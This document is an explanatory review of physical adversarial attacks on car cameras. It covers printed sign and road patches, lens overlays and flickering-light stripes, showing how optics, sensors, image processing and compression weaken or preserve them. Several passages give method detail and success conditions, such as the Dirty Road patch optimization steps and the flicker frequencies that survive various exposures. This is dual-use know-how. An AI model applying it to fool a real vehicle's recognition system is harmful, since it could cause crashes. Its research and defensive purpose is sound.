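# Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Cameras: How the Sensing Chain Shapes What Reaches the Recognition Model

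## From road scene to recognition software

Adversarial attacks on vehicle cameras are attempts to make a car's recognition software make mistakes by interfering with the images it receives. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on a stop sign, shine a flickering light into a lens, or alter image data on the cable between camera and computer. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang et al., 2022) traces the research to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that calculated changes to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer.

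Automated driving turned that finding into a safety problem. Cameras cost less than radar or laser scanners, and *SoK*, a review of 48 attack studies (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes them as the preferred sensor for many automated vehicles. Planning software relies on the recognition software's output, and control software relies on the plan, so a recognition error can make the vehicle steer wrongly or stop suddenly.

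Light from the road scene passes through a windshield and a lens, a sensor turns it into numbers, and software turns the numbers into a picture. Other software may then shrink, compress, transmit or skip the picture. The sensing chain is everything between the road scene and the recognition model. An adversarial signal is a change that an attacker makes to the scene, the light, the sensor or the data to cause the model to err. The signal survives a stage of the chain if it can still change the model's output after that stage.

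### The four layers

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) is a "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' name for a structured review. It divides the path from road scene to recognition software into four layers: physical world, sensor, data preparation and application. The layers are conceptual, and one chip may do the work of two of them.

The physical world is everything in the camera's field of view that emits or reflects light, including sunbeams, shadows and weather as well as signs and pedestrians.

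In the sensor layer, a lens focuses the light onto an array of light-sensitive elements. These elements measure only brightness, so a color filter array lets one color through to each. In the common Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block has one red, one blue and two green filters. The car industry also uses variants with some clear filters. The exposure time is how long each row of elements collects light for one image. A readout circuit then converts the measurements into digital values. Most current sensors use a rolling shutter, which reads out row by row, so different rows record slightly different moments. Many automotive sensors also offer high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which keeps detail in both dark and bright areas, often by combining several exposures.

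The main component of the data preparation layer is the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into a color image. The sensor measures only one color at each point, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighboring points. It usually also quantizes the result, rounding values to a coarser scale so that each pixel takes fewer bits than in the raw data. It may also correct color and tone, suppress noise, and crop or scale the image to the size the next program requires.

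The application layer holds the recognition model, typically an object detector. This is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. Software in this layer also sends instructions back to earlier layers, for example to adjust the exposure. An attacker's bright light in one corner of the scene can therefore lead the camera to darken the whole picture.

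Security researchers have studied these layers unevenly. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues sorted, 15 concern the sensor, 14 the physical world and 8 the application. Only 5 concern data preparation, even though every picture goes through it.

### Three chains, and where each one compresses

Kühr and colleagues add that ISPs can often apply lossy compression, which shrinks image files by discarding some detail. How engineers connect the parts determines whether a recognition model receives the compressed version. Three arrangements are common, and readers can easily mistake a study of one for a study of another.

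In a factory-installed system, the camera feeds a processor inside the car. NVIDIA's documentation for an older release of its Tegra software describes a multi-camera application that captures and processes images, then sends uncompressed frames to an encoder, which compresses them for storage. Factory recognition models therefore probably receive uncompressed images, but this example is a chip supplier's application with no driving model, and carmakers may build their own systems differently. Saved clips don't settle the question. TeslaTap's *Viewing Dashcam Video*, an enthusiasts' guide, says that Tesla cars record in H.265, a widely used video compression standard, but the driving software may never read those recordings.

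An add-on device can recognize and record at the same time. The best-documented example is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma. A driver-assistance system warns the driver or partly controls the car, while the driver remains responsible. The *openpilot Documentation* lists adaptive cruise control, automated lane centering, and collision and lane-departure warnings for more than 250 supported cars. The software runs on a device behind the windshield.

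According to ai-hpc's *camerad*, an independent guide to the openpilot code, the image signal processor (ISP) of a Qualcomm chip processes the raw sensor data. The camera program then places the finished frames in shared memory, where the driving model reads them. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, also independent, describes the same route, at 20 frames a second, for the newer version, in which comma has split the driving model into a vision part and a policy part.

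Openpilot's test code also suggests that the driving model receives uncompressed frames. In a copy on the site of Qodo, a software-testing company, the simulated camera frame for the model has one and a half bytes per pixel. This matches an uncompressed frame in the YUV 4:2:0 format, which stores four brightness values and two color values for every block of four pixels, or six bytes per block. The size of a compressed frame would vary with its content. The encoder works on a separate branch. In openpilot's encoder test, which Qodo also reproduces, the full-resolution road recording is an H.265 file with an expected size of about 2.5 million bytes, and a low-resolution version is 130,000 bytes.

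Openpilot's driving model receives images that have not been compressed by a video codec, but their color has lower resolution than their brightness. This alone may remove a signal that depends on color differences between adjacent pixels.

Munic, a vendor of in-vehicle computing, documents a similar fork in which the device sends each frame in parallel to the dashcam encoder and to a branch that crops and resizes it for the recognition model. (A dashcam is a windshield-mounted camera that records compressed video; some models also run driver-assistance software.) But according to Munic's documentation, the same device also accepts streams from network cameras, which normally compress their video before sending it. A recognition model on such a stream would receive decoded video with compression losses, even though it runs inside the car.

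Finally, people and programs analyze recorded or streamed video away from the car. This video is nearly always compressed before recognition. Garmin's *Videos on Your Computer* states that its dashcams store video in H.265, and Klashwerks' *Raven Video Spotlight* describes a connected fleet camera that records in H.265 and also offers live streaming. By default, openpilot uploads driving data, including road video, and comma uses this data to train better models. A signal that has no effect on a drive could therefore, in principle, still reach a later model through its training data if the signal survives compression.

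Much of the research also relies on recorded video or saved images, whatever vehicle it concerns. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an openpilot driving model on videos from a public dataset. They inserted their perturbations into the recorded frames, so the perturbations never passed through a lens, a sensor or an encoder. Kühr and colleagues built a test bench from a small computer and a camera module, in which software saves the processed picture as a JPEG file for the detector to read. Their experiment therefore includes compression, which openpilot's live path does not.

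### The adversarial example, and the chain as a formula

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. Let f be the model and z a digital image that it classifies correctly. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's task as an optimization problem of finding the smallest perturbation δ for which f(z + δ) ≠ f(z). "Smallest" may refer to the number of changed pixels, to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, or to the largest change in any one pixel.

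Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. One account, from Goodfellow and colleagues, starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker raises pixels with positive weights by a tiny amount ε and lowers those with negative weights by the same amount, the total rises by ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|. With a million pixels, that sum is large even though each pixel barely changes.

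This works only if the perturbation is aligned with the weights, since random noise mostly cancels itself out. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, random noise on the car ahead changed the driving model's distance estimate by 0.30 meters on average at ranges up to 20 meters, while an optimized perturbation changed it by 34.45 meters. On a stop-sign detector, however, the same optimized method did less damage than random noise.

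An attacker on the street cannot add δ to a digital image. The attacker changes the scene, and the model receives

C(P(S(G(x + d))))

where x is the scene, d the adversarial signal, G the geometry and optics, S the sensor, P the processing and C the compression. In openpilot's live path, C drops out. The order matters, because every function works on whatever the previous one has left.

Averaging can erase a signal before it reaches the model. Suppose d alternately brightens and darkens narrow stripes by equal amounts. Close up, each stripe fills its own column of pixels and the model receives the full pattern. From twice the distance, two stripes fall on each pixel, and the brightening and darkening cancel. Noise suppression and downscaling in the ISP have a similar effect. Rounding removes many changes smaller than a rounding step, and a pixel already at its maximum value cannot get brighter.

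For small signals the point has a compact form. Write T for the whole chain, J for the matrix that records how strongly each value in the final image responds to each point of the scene, and g for the gradient of the model's score, meaning the direction in which the score changes fastest. Then

change in score ≈ g · (J d) = (Jᵀg) · d

An attacker who studies only the model learns g and shapes the signal to match it. On the street, the signal's effect depends instead on Jᵀg, which is g carried back through the sensing chain. If J suppresses fine detail and g consists mostly of fine detail, a signal that works perfectly on the digital image has almost no effect as a print. Even this approximation fails when the chain clips or rounds values.

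Physical attacks therefore tend to be conspicuous. Wei and colleagues note that digital perturbations can be too faint for the eye to notice, whereas physical ones must be strong enough for a sensor to capture. Physical attacks usually take the form of an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that is optimized against a model and strongly visible in the one area it covers. According to Wei and colleagues, existing methods usually compromise between effectiveness, inconspicuousness and robustness to changing conditions, because these three goals conflict.

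### Optimizing for the average view

A car approaches a sign from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, so the attacker faces a whole range of chains T. The common remedy is expectation over transformation. It goes back to Athalye and colleagues, who in 2018 made three-dimensional objects that a classifier misread from various viewing angles. The attacker looks for the signal d that minimizes

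E[ L( f(t(x + d)), y* ) ]

Here t is a randomly drawn set of simulated conditions, y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, L is a loss that shrinks as the model's output approaches y*, and E is the average over many draws.

A program samples a batch of viewing conditions, renders the pattern under each (smaller, tilted, darker, blurred), and computes how changing each part of the pattern would affect the loss. It averages these effects, adjusts the pattern slightly, and repeats the process with new conditions. Over many rounds, details that help in some views but hurt in others cancel out, so the final pattern is usually coarser and bolder than a purely digital perturbation.

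Chen and colleagues describe the objective behind Robust Physical Perturbations, a 2018 attack on objects such as stop signs. The objective adds two terms to the average loss. One limits the pattern's size and confines it to the sign's surface, and the other penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

The method covers only what the attacker includes in the simulation. If the simulation varies distance and brightness but leaves out the rolling shutter, the ISP or the encoder, the optimization does not prepare the pattern for those stages. These stages are also hard to simulate. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that many ISPs are proprietary and follow no common standard, which makes them black boxes to outsiders. Averaging can also mislead the attacker, since a pattern that always works at close range and never works from afar may still have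 a fairly good average.

### Where the signal enters

The formula above puts d in the scene, which is right for stickers, posters and images projected onto a sign, because these signals have to pass through the entire chain.

Attackers can use other signals to exploit the physics of the camera. Light aimed into the lens can saturate the sensor or interact with its row-by-row readout, sound can shake a movable lens, and electromagnetic interference can disturb the circuits. In the formula, light and electromagnetic interference change how S operates, while sound changes G because the lens is part of the optics. Only the light has to pass through the lens to work.

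Other attack signals enter as data, after the sensor. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them. Such a signal skips G and S, and the model receives something like C(P(S(G(x)) + d)). If the attacker reaches the last buffer before the model, no later stage can weaken the signal.

Published classifications divide camera attacks in different ways. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, separates digital, physical and "physics-based" attacks, the last of which exploit hardware weaknesses. Wei and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker modifies the object, the camera or the space between them. They count rolling-shutter attacks as modifying the camera, although such an attack may need only a lamp some meters away. Kühr and colleagues avoid this difficulty by recording both an attack's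 entry point and the layer where it takes effect, and they use both to rate its risk. For a rolling-shutter attack, the entry point is the physical world and the layer is the sensor.

A sensing chain can also create an adversarial signal. Some image-scaling attacks, for example, hide a second picture in a large image, and the hidden picture becomes visible only after the software shrinks the image.

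### What attackers want and what they know

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report a false one. If the detector reports every box with a confidence score above some threshold, hiding a real sign means pushing its score below the threshold, and making a false one appear means pushing the score of an empty patch of road or wall above it. Misclassification is an intermediate case in which the detector finds the sign but gives it the wrong label. These attacks differ in how much of the signal has to reach the detector. Heavy blur may be enough to hide an object, but a false stop sign is convincing only if its structure reaches the detector intact.

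In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about its internals. A black-box attacker may send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs, or may build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Researchers define "grey-box" inconsistently. Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks, while Wei and colleagues reserve "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

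These labels cover only the model, not the rest of the chain. An attacker with a complete copy of a driving model may know nothing about the ISP in front of it, and so know g but not J. An attacker can also flood a sensor with light without knowing anything about the model.

Reports of attack success also need careful reading, because success can be measured per frame or at system level. Per-frame success is the share of individual images in which the model errs, while system-level success means that the vehicle's overall function fails. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included in the test.

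## Camera position, distance and the windshield

Geometry and optics affect an adversarial signal before anything else in the sensing chain does. If a detail on a printed pattern is too small, oblique or blurred when its light reaches the sensor, no later stage can recover it.

### How large a sign appears

The pinhole relation treats the lens as a single point through which light travels in straight lines:

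size in pixels = focal length in pixels × object size / distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. For an image 1,280 pixels wide with an assumed 50° field of view, the focal length is 640 / tan 25°, or about 1,372 pixels. A sign 0.75 m wide spans about 21 pixels at 50 m and 103 at 10 m. A 5 cm detail on that sign spans about 1.4 pixels at 50 m and 7 at 10 m.

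At 50 m, an attacker has roughly 21 by 21 pixels to work with, however good the printer is. Stripes 1 cm wide become narrower than one pixel at about 14 m and begin to average out, while a broad dark blotch remains visible much farther away. A pattern that has to work while the car can still brake comfortably therefore needs coarse structure, and fine detail can only add to the effect at close range.

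### Mounting height, offset and tilt

Turning a camera changes where objects appear in the picture and stretches them slightly, but unlike moving the camera, it doesn't change which side of each object is visible. If the tilt is known, software can largely correct the image, but it can't recover anything that has left the frame. In the example, one degree of tilt shifts the picture by about 24 pixels, which matters mainly if the system crops the image before recognition.

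Moving the camera changes the angle at which it views a surface, and rotating the image cannot undo that. A flat pattern viewed at an angle θ from head-on appears compressed in one direction to cos θ of its full size. It loses about 3% of its width at 15°, 29% at 45° and 50% at 60°.

Realistic differences in camera mounting only slightly change the angle at which a camera sees an upright surface. Suppose the center of a sign is 2.5 m above the road and 10 m ahead. A camera 1.1 m above the road looks up at it by about 8°, and a camera at 1.7 m by about 5°. Moving the camera 30 cm sideways changes the horizontal angle to a roadside sign by less than two degrees. The rear of a vehicle in the same lane is an even easier surface for an attacker to use, because it faces the following camera almost directly.

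Road-surface patterns are much more sensitive. For a stretch of flat road of length L that begins at distance D, seen from height h, the vertical extent in the image is approximately

focal length in pixels × h × (1/D − 1/(D + L))

One meter of road measured lengthwise at 10 m fills about 14 pixel rows when the camera is 1.1 m high and 21 when it is 1.7 m high. At 30 m, it fills fewer than 3 rows from either height. One meter across the lane at 10 m spans 137 pixels, so the camera records a road pattern heavily squashed along the direction of travel, especially when the camera is low. Moving the camera 30 cm sideways also shears the pattern, shifting its parts by 41 pixels at 10 m but only 14 at 30 m. A road pattern tuned for a low sedan could therefore look quite different in a van's camera image.

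Experiments that change only the camera's mounting seem to be rare. The closest is in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), which tested four camera heights between 1.1 and 1.7 m at starting distances of 50, 75 and 100 m. The attack succeeded in all 12 cases, so the test cannot show at what height it would begin to weaken. The title also describes a runtime attack, so the result may not carry over to a pattern printed in advance for one camera.

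Roll, or rotation in the image plane, can defeat a pattern that was not designed to handle it. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) gives the example of a pothole that causes roll by rocking the car on its suspension. In its tests, with the camera 7 m from the patch, the better patches trained without rotation succeeded almost every time when upright but less often when rotated.

### Road patches and truck rears

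The best-known road-surface attack targeted openpilot's lane-centering software. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) disguised an adversarial pattern as dirt on a patch of repaired asphalt to make the software steer the car out of its lane. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long.

The length has a mechanical reason. Openpilot limits how fast the steering angle may change, so fooling it for a single frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. The attack has to work on frame after frame, and each success changes the view in the next frame because the car has begun to turn. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the drive inside the optimization:

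1. They converted each recorded camera frame into a bird's-eye view and placed the patch on the road.
2. A simple model of the car's motion predicted where the car would be after the previous steering command, and they shifted and rotated the view to match.
3. They converted the result back to the driver's perspective, cropped it as openpilot does, and fed it to the software.
4. They computed how changes to the patch would bend the detected lane, averaged this over all frames with more weight on frames in which the patch looked larger, and adjusted the patch.

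They tested 80 scenarios, using 40 ten-second clips with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they used as a driver's average reaction time. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

These results are for openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019, and comma has since replaced the driving model. In the 80 scenarios, Sato and colleagues also inserted the patch digitally into recorded frames. The patch had the correct perspective and the optimization included some blur, but the patch's pixels had not passed through a windshield or a lens. Sato and colleagues do report that the attack tolerates different viewing angles. They also replayed an attack in a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials.

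In *Demo*, a 2021 workshop paper, DiPalma, Wang and colleagues targeted the back of a box truck instead. They reasoned that a highly automated car can look up traffic signs on a detailed map but has to detect a truck as it drives. The truck is also larger in the image. If its rear is 2.5 m wide, it spans about 69 pixels at 50 m in the example camera, more than three times as many as the sign. In a white-box attack, they optimized a patch to hide the truck across simulated rotations, sizes and crops. In a simulator, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped behind a truck with a harmless patch but failed to detect the truck with the adversarial one. The paper shows that the attack can cause a crash in simulation, but it gives no success rate.

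### Dashcams, factory cameras and several cameras at once

Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker can get a car of the same model as the victim's and drive it along the target road to record what its camera sees. This assumption is reasonable for a factory windshield camera because the manufacturer mounts it in the same place in every car of that model, so measurements from one car apply to the others.

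Owners install dashcams by hand, often wherever they do not block the view. The camera's height, sideways offset and tilt therefore vary from car to car, even when the device and its software are identical. The position of Openpilot's device also varies, since one driving model has to work in cars of very different shapes. An attacker targeting many of these cars has to optimize over a range of mountings, which usually makes the attack somewhat weaker for each one.

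In a multi-camera layout, a camera's field of view matters more than its position. The following table applies the pinhole relation to three assumed cameras, each with an image 1,280 pixels wide. Real wide-angle lenses depart from this relation, so the last row is only a rough guide.

| Field of view | 0.75 m sign at 50 m | 0.75 m sign at 10 m | 5 cm detail at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 36 pixels | 179 pixels | 12 pixels |
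| 50° | 21 pixels | 103 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 120° | 6 pixels | 28 pixels | 2 pixels |

The narrow camera can capture detail in a print that the wide camera blurs. Whether this protects the car depends on how the software combines the cameras. If a detection from any one camera is enough, a hiding attack has to work at every scale at which the sign would otherwise be recognizable, while an appearing attack has to work on only one camera.

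### Printed patches on signs

In an early test of distance and angle, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put posters and black-and-white stickers on stop signs so that a model would read them as speed limit signs. They photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and up to 60° off-axis, keeping the camera's height roughly constant. The poster worked in all 15 positions, and the sticker designs worked in 67% to 100% of them, depending on the design and the model. Against one model, the stickers worked head-on at every distance and failed in only three positions, all off-axis.

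They then drove toward a sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone mounted on the car, starting about 250 feet (76 m) away, and tested every tenth frame. The poster fooled the model in all of these frames, and the stickers fooled one model in 84.8% of them and another in 87.5%.

Those numbers are weaker evidence about a driving car than they seem. The models were classifiers, which label a picture that already contains a sign, and the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand. A car's detector has to find the sign first. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the model still misread the sign in 90% to 100% of cases but gave the attacker's chosen label in only 60% to 70% on average.

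*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, early 2026) tested patches on a printed stop sign in front of a QCar, a small laboratory test vehicle. The detector ran on an embedded computer. An image generator had produced the patches, so they looked like blurry animals rather than noise. The car and sign stood still during each 15-second trial while the researchers recorded the detector's confidence that the sign was a stop sign. They varied the distance from 0.30 to 0.90 m and used three patch sizes and three positions on the sign. They also tested plain white and black squares, which hide part of the sign without any adversarial design.

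For the largest patches, averaged over the three positions, confidence changed as follows:

| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Three learned patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
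| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At close range, the learned patches lowered the detector's confidence slightly more than the plain squares did. At 0.60 m the black square lowered it more than any learned patch, and at 0.90 m the white square did. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from covering the sign. Small learned patches had less effect, lowering confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 at 0.30 m and almost not at all from 0.45 m onward. Even the strongest result left an average confidence of about 0.42, and whether the detector then misses the sign depends on its threshold.

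The distances are hard to translate to a full-size road, but the share of the image covered by the patch allows a rough comparison. At 0.30 m, the large patch covered 14.2% of the image. In a 1,280 by 720 image from the example camera, a patch the size of a whole 0.75 m sign would cover that much only at less than 3 m. At that range, a roadside sign would probably have left the frame.

Learned patches compare better with plain ones in digital tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured mean average precision, a standard score for how completely and correctly a detector finds objects. On one common image collection, the score averaged over three detectors was 50% with white patches, 54% with gray ones and 28% with their learned patch. However, they pasted each patch onto the center of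 the object at a fixed proportion of its size, with no printer or camera in between. The two results are compatible if the learned structure is lost on the way through the camera and the patch then only hides part of the object. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

Simulations can also overstate how well a patch works at steep angles. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches on seven objects, including three traffic signs, from an average of about 305 viewpoints per object. At less than 1 m, the patches fooled a classifier in 63% of images within 15° of head-on, 30% between 15° and 45°, and 0.2% beyond 45°. The usual simulation, which warps a flat patch to fit the view and pastes it into the image, predicted 60% beyond 45°. Many published figures come from simulations of this kind.

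Success did not always decline with angle. At distances of 1 to 3 m, it was 67% beyond 45°, though with only seven objects, one or two may largely determine the result for a given range. Beyond 3 m, success was 20% to 25%. Yuan and Zhang also built three-dimensional reconstructions of the scenes, which matched the photographs closely at short range but overestimated success beyond 3 m. This overestimate is a problem for driving research, where nearly all the relevant distances are longer than 3 m.

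Some patterns do work from farther away. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an appearing attack, a 60 cm square poster that detectors mistake for a stop sign although it lacks the word "STOP". They filmed it from up to 30 m away with a camera set to the same focal length and resolution as Apollo's. In daylight and viewed head-on, the poster fooled the detector Faster R-CNN in 100% of frames at every distance. Against YOLO v4, its success rate fell from 100% within 5 m to 17% between 25 and 30 m.

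At 30 m such a poster would span 27 pixels in the example camera. That is enough to show its overall shape and colors, which may be why this attack holds up better than finely patterned ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLO v4 may be poor at detecting small objects, in which case it would also miss real signs at that range. The result therefore depends on both the distance and how small an object the detector can recognize.

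Attacks on vision-language models, a newer kind of model that processes images together with text, follow the same trend. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), success fell from 78% at 5 m to 56% at 10 m. It was also lower at a camera pitch of 22.5° than at steeper angles. If pitch is measured from the horizontal, even 22.5°, the smallest angle tested, is a view from well above, whereas a windshield camera views the car ahead almost horizontally.

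### Reflections, refraction and dirt

Clean glass probably removes less of a printed pattern than distance does. A flat pane shifts light sideways without changing its direction. In a steeply raked windshield 5 mm thick, where light strikes at 60° from the perpendicular, the shift is about 2.6 mm, or less than half a pixel for a sign 10 m away. Curved or uneven glass also changes the light's direction slightly. A deflection of 0.05° would move a point in the image by about 1.2 pixels at any distance, which could disturb a pattern that relies on individual pixels but would hardly affect a coarse one.

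Reflections matter more. At 60°, each surface of the glass reflects about 9% of ordinary light, compared with 4% head-on. The camera can make up for the lost light with a longer exposure, but the inner surface also reflects the dashboard into the lens, which adds a veil of light to the scene. If two parts of a pattern have brightnesses of 100 and 60, a veil of 20 raises them to 120 and 80, and the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) drops from 25% to 20%. A factory camera close to the glass, with a dark hood beneath it, avoids most of this reflection, while a dashcam hanging farther back above a pale dashboard picks up more of it. Ordinary glass also lets near-infrared light through, including light from the infrared lamps used in some attacks.

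Dirt and raindrops on the windshield are far out of focus. For a lens focused on the distance, a point on the glass spreads into a disk whose width is

blur in pixels ≈ focal length in pixels × aperture diameter / distance to the glass

With an assumed aperture of 2 mm and glass 5 cm away, a point on the glass blurs into a disk about 55 pixels wide. A speck of dirt 1 mm across blocks at most a quarter of the light from any distant point, so it looks like a soft, dim spot. It weakens both an attack pattern behind it and the real sign. Eykholt and colleagues list debris on the camera among the conditions a physical attack has to withstand, but they did not test it.

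### Patterns on the lens

An attacker can also use this blur by fixing a pattern to the lens or just in front of it, the closest possible placement. The pattern moves with the camera, so it covers the same pixels in every frame, and its size and angle don't change with the car's distance from the sign. This close to the lens, the pattern can only appear as soft blobs of color.

*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier attacks of this type, by Li and colleagues in 2019 and Zolfi and colleagues in 2021. In both, the attacker prints a pattern on transparent film and sticks the film to the camera. The pattern cannot change afterward, so one design must work on every sign along the route.

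Han and colleagues' own system, EvilEye, replaces the film with a see-through display. A second sensor or a GPS receiver determines which sign is coming, and the display then shows a pattern prepared for it. The researchers built these patterns from blurred colored dots because small pixel-level changes would be lost before reaching the recognition model. They measured this part of the sensing chain by showing the camera 10,000 random dot patterns, then trained a neural network on the results to predict how the camera would record other patterns. Over 1,000 sampled routes, switching patterns from sign to sign worked significantly better than using one fixed pattern.

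EvilEye fooled a sign classifier in 100% of frames at up to 600 lux, about as bright as a sheltered spot on an overcast afternoon, and in 89% at 3,000 lux. Detectors were harder to fool in bright light. In direct sunlight, the system needed a dark filter in front of the display to block about 90% of the incoming light. The signs were models 3 cm across, placed at most 47 cm from the camera, a distance representing 12 m for a full-size sign.

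The main obstacle is that someone has to attach the device directly in front of the camera. With a windshield camera, this means getting into the car or fixing something to the outside of the glass, in the path of the wipers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the camera can be difficult to reach and that automated vehicles often detect obstructions and switch off functions such as automatic steering. Each pattern also works only for the camera it was made for, and a hardware or software update can weaken it. An attacker with that much access to a parked car has simpler ways to do harm, but few of them would resemble a dirty lens as closely.

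## Rolling shutters and rapidly modulated light

Besides printed patterns, an attacker can use a lamp whose brightness changes rapidly, because a rolling shutter turns those changes into a pattern in the picture. The lamp appears steady to people nearby. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 cycles a second, and lamps can easily flicker much faster than that.

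### From flicker to stripes

Suppose a sensor has 1,080 rows and takes 30 ms to read them, so each row starts about 28 microseconds after the one above it. A white wall is lit by a lamp whose brightness rises and falls smoothly 1,000 times a second. If the top row collects its light when the lamp is brightest, the row 18 places down starts half a millisecond later, when the lamp is dimmest, and the row 36 places down starts when it is brightest again. The picture shows horizontal stripes that repeat every 36 rows, although the wall is evenly lit at any given moment. A lamp with separate red, green and blue elements can give the stripes different colors.

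The width of the stripes in the image depends on the lamp and the sensor, so they don't shrink with distance as a printed pattern does. Fewer of them therefore fit on a sign that is farther away. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image with a 50° field of view, a 0.75 m sign is about 154 rows tall at 10 m, enough for four repeats of the pattern. At 50 m it is 31 rows tall, too short for one repeat.

### Why exposure time decides survival

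Each row records the average light over the exposure time T. For a lamp that varies sinusoidally at frequency f, averaging leaves the stripes in place but multiplies their contrast by

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

| Exposure time | Contrast left at 1,000 Hz | Contrast left at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.5 ms | 64% | over 99% |
| 1 ms | 0% | 98% |
| 1.5 ms | 21% | 96% |
| 4.5 ms | 7% | 70% |
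| 10 ms | 0% | 0% |

With a 1 ms exposure, the fast pattern vanishes because every row collects exactly one full cycle of the lamp. At 1.5 ms, some contrast returns because half a cycle is left over, but each further return at a longer exposure is weaker.

Stripes from a lamp modulated at a lower frequency remain visible at longer exposures (right-hand column), but they are wider. At 100 Hz they repeat every 360 rows, so a sign 154 rows tall shows little more than a gradual change of shade. Several distinct stripes fit on a sign only if the exposure is much shorter than the time the shutter takes to cross it. In the example, the shutter crosses the sign in 4.3 ms at 10 m and 0.9 ms at 50 m.

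Cameras use short exposures in bright light. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin’*, found that a surveillance camera set its exposure to 32 µs on a sunny day and 200 µs on a cloudy one. At either setting, a 1,000 Hz pattern keeps more than 90% of its contrast. The paper gives typical light levels of over 30,000 lux at midday, about 400 at sunset and close to zero at night. If a camera adjusts only its exposure time, a drop from 30,000 to 400 lux lengthens a 32 µs exposure 75 times, to 2.4 ms, which leaves 13% of the contrast. Fine stripes are therefore mainly a daytime threat, although in daylight the attacker's lamp must also be bright enough to show against the sunlight.

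Ordinary LED traffic lights and vehicle lamps cause a related problem because many of them pulse. If a lamp pulses 90 times a second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a camera with a 0.1 ms exposure misses the pulse in about nine frames out of ten, and a lit traffic light looks dark in those frames. Many automotive sensors therefore offer LED flicker mitigation. The simplest version exposes for at least one full cycle, about 11 ms at 90 Hz, often with less sensitive pixels so that daylight doesn't saturate them.

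An exposure that long would also leave at most about 3% of a 1,000 Hz pattern. But some designs collect light in short slices spread over the cycle. If the slices are evenly spaced, they can all catch a lamp at the same point of its own cycle, and the stripes remain. HDR sensors may also combine a long exposure with short ones that still record stripes. (Domeke and colleagues use pulsed light to attack the combining step itself.) So a camera may still be vulnerable even if its data sheet lists flicker mitigation.

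### Light on the object and light into the lens

In 2021, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations*, used the effect to make an image classifier give a label of the attacker's choice. Their lamp shone on the object, and they described each pixel of the resulting picture as

pixel value = A + B × g(row)

Here A is the pixel's value under the surrounding light alone, B is what the lamp adds at full power, and g is the lamp's average brightness during that row's exposure, from 0 to 1. Two photographs, one with the lamp off and one with it fully on, are enough to calculate A and B. A program can then optimize the light signal by expectation over transformation, with the rolling shutter included in the simulation. Sayles and colleagues averaged over viewpoints, color errors, and every possible delay between lamp and camera. They included the delays because the attacker doesn't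 know when a frame begins.

Each stripe crosses the whole object in a single translucent color, so an attacker cannot produce every wrong label. In simulation, the attack made the classifier label a coffee mug as perfume in 99% of cases but a rifle as binoculars in only 35%.

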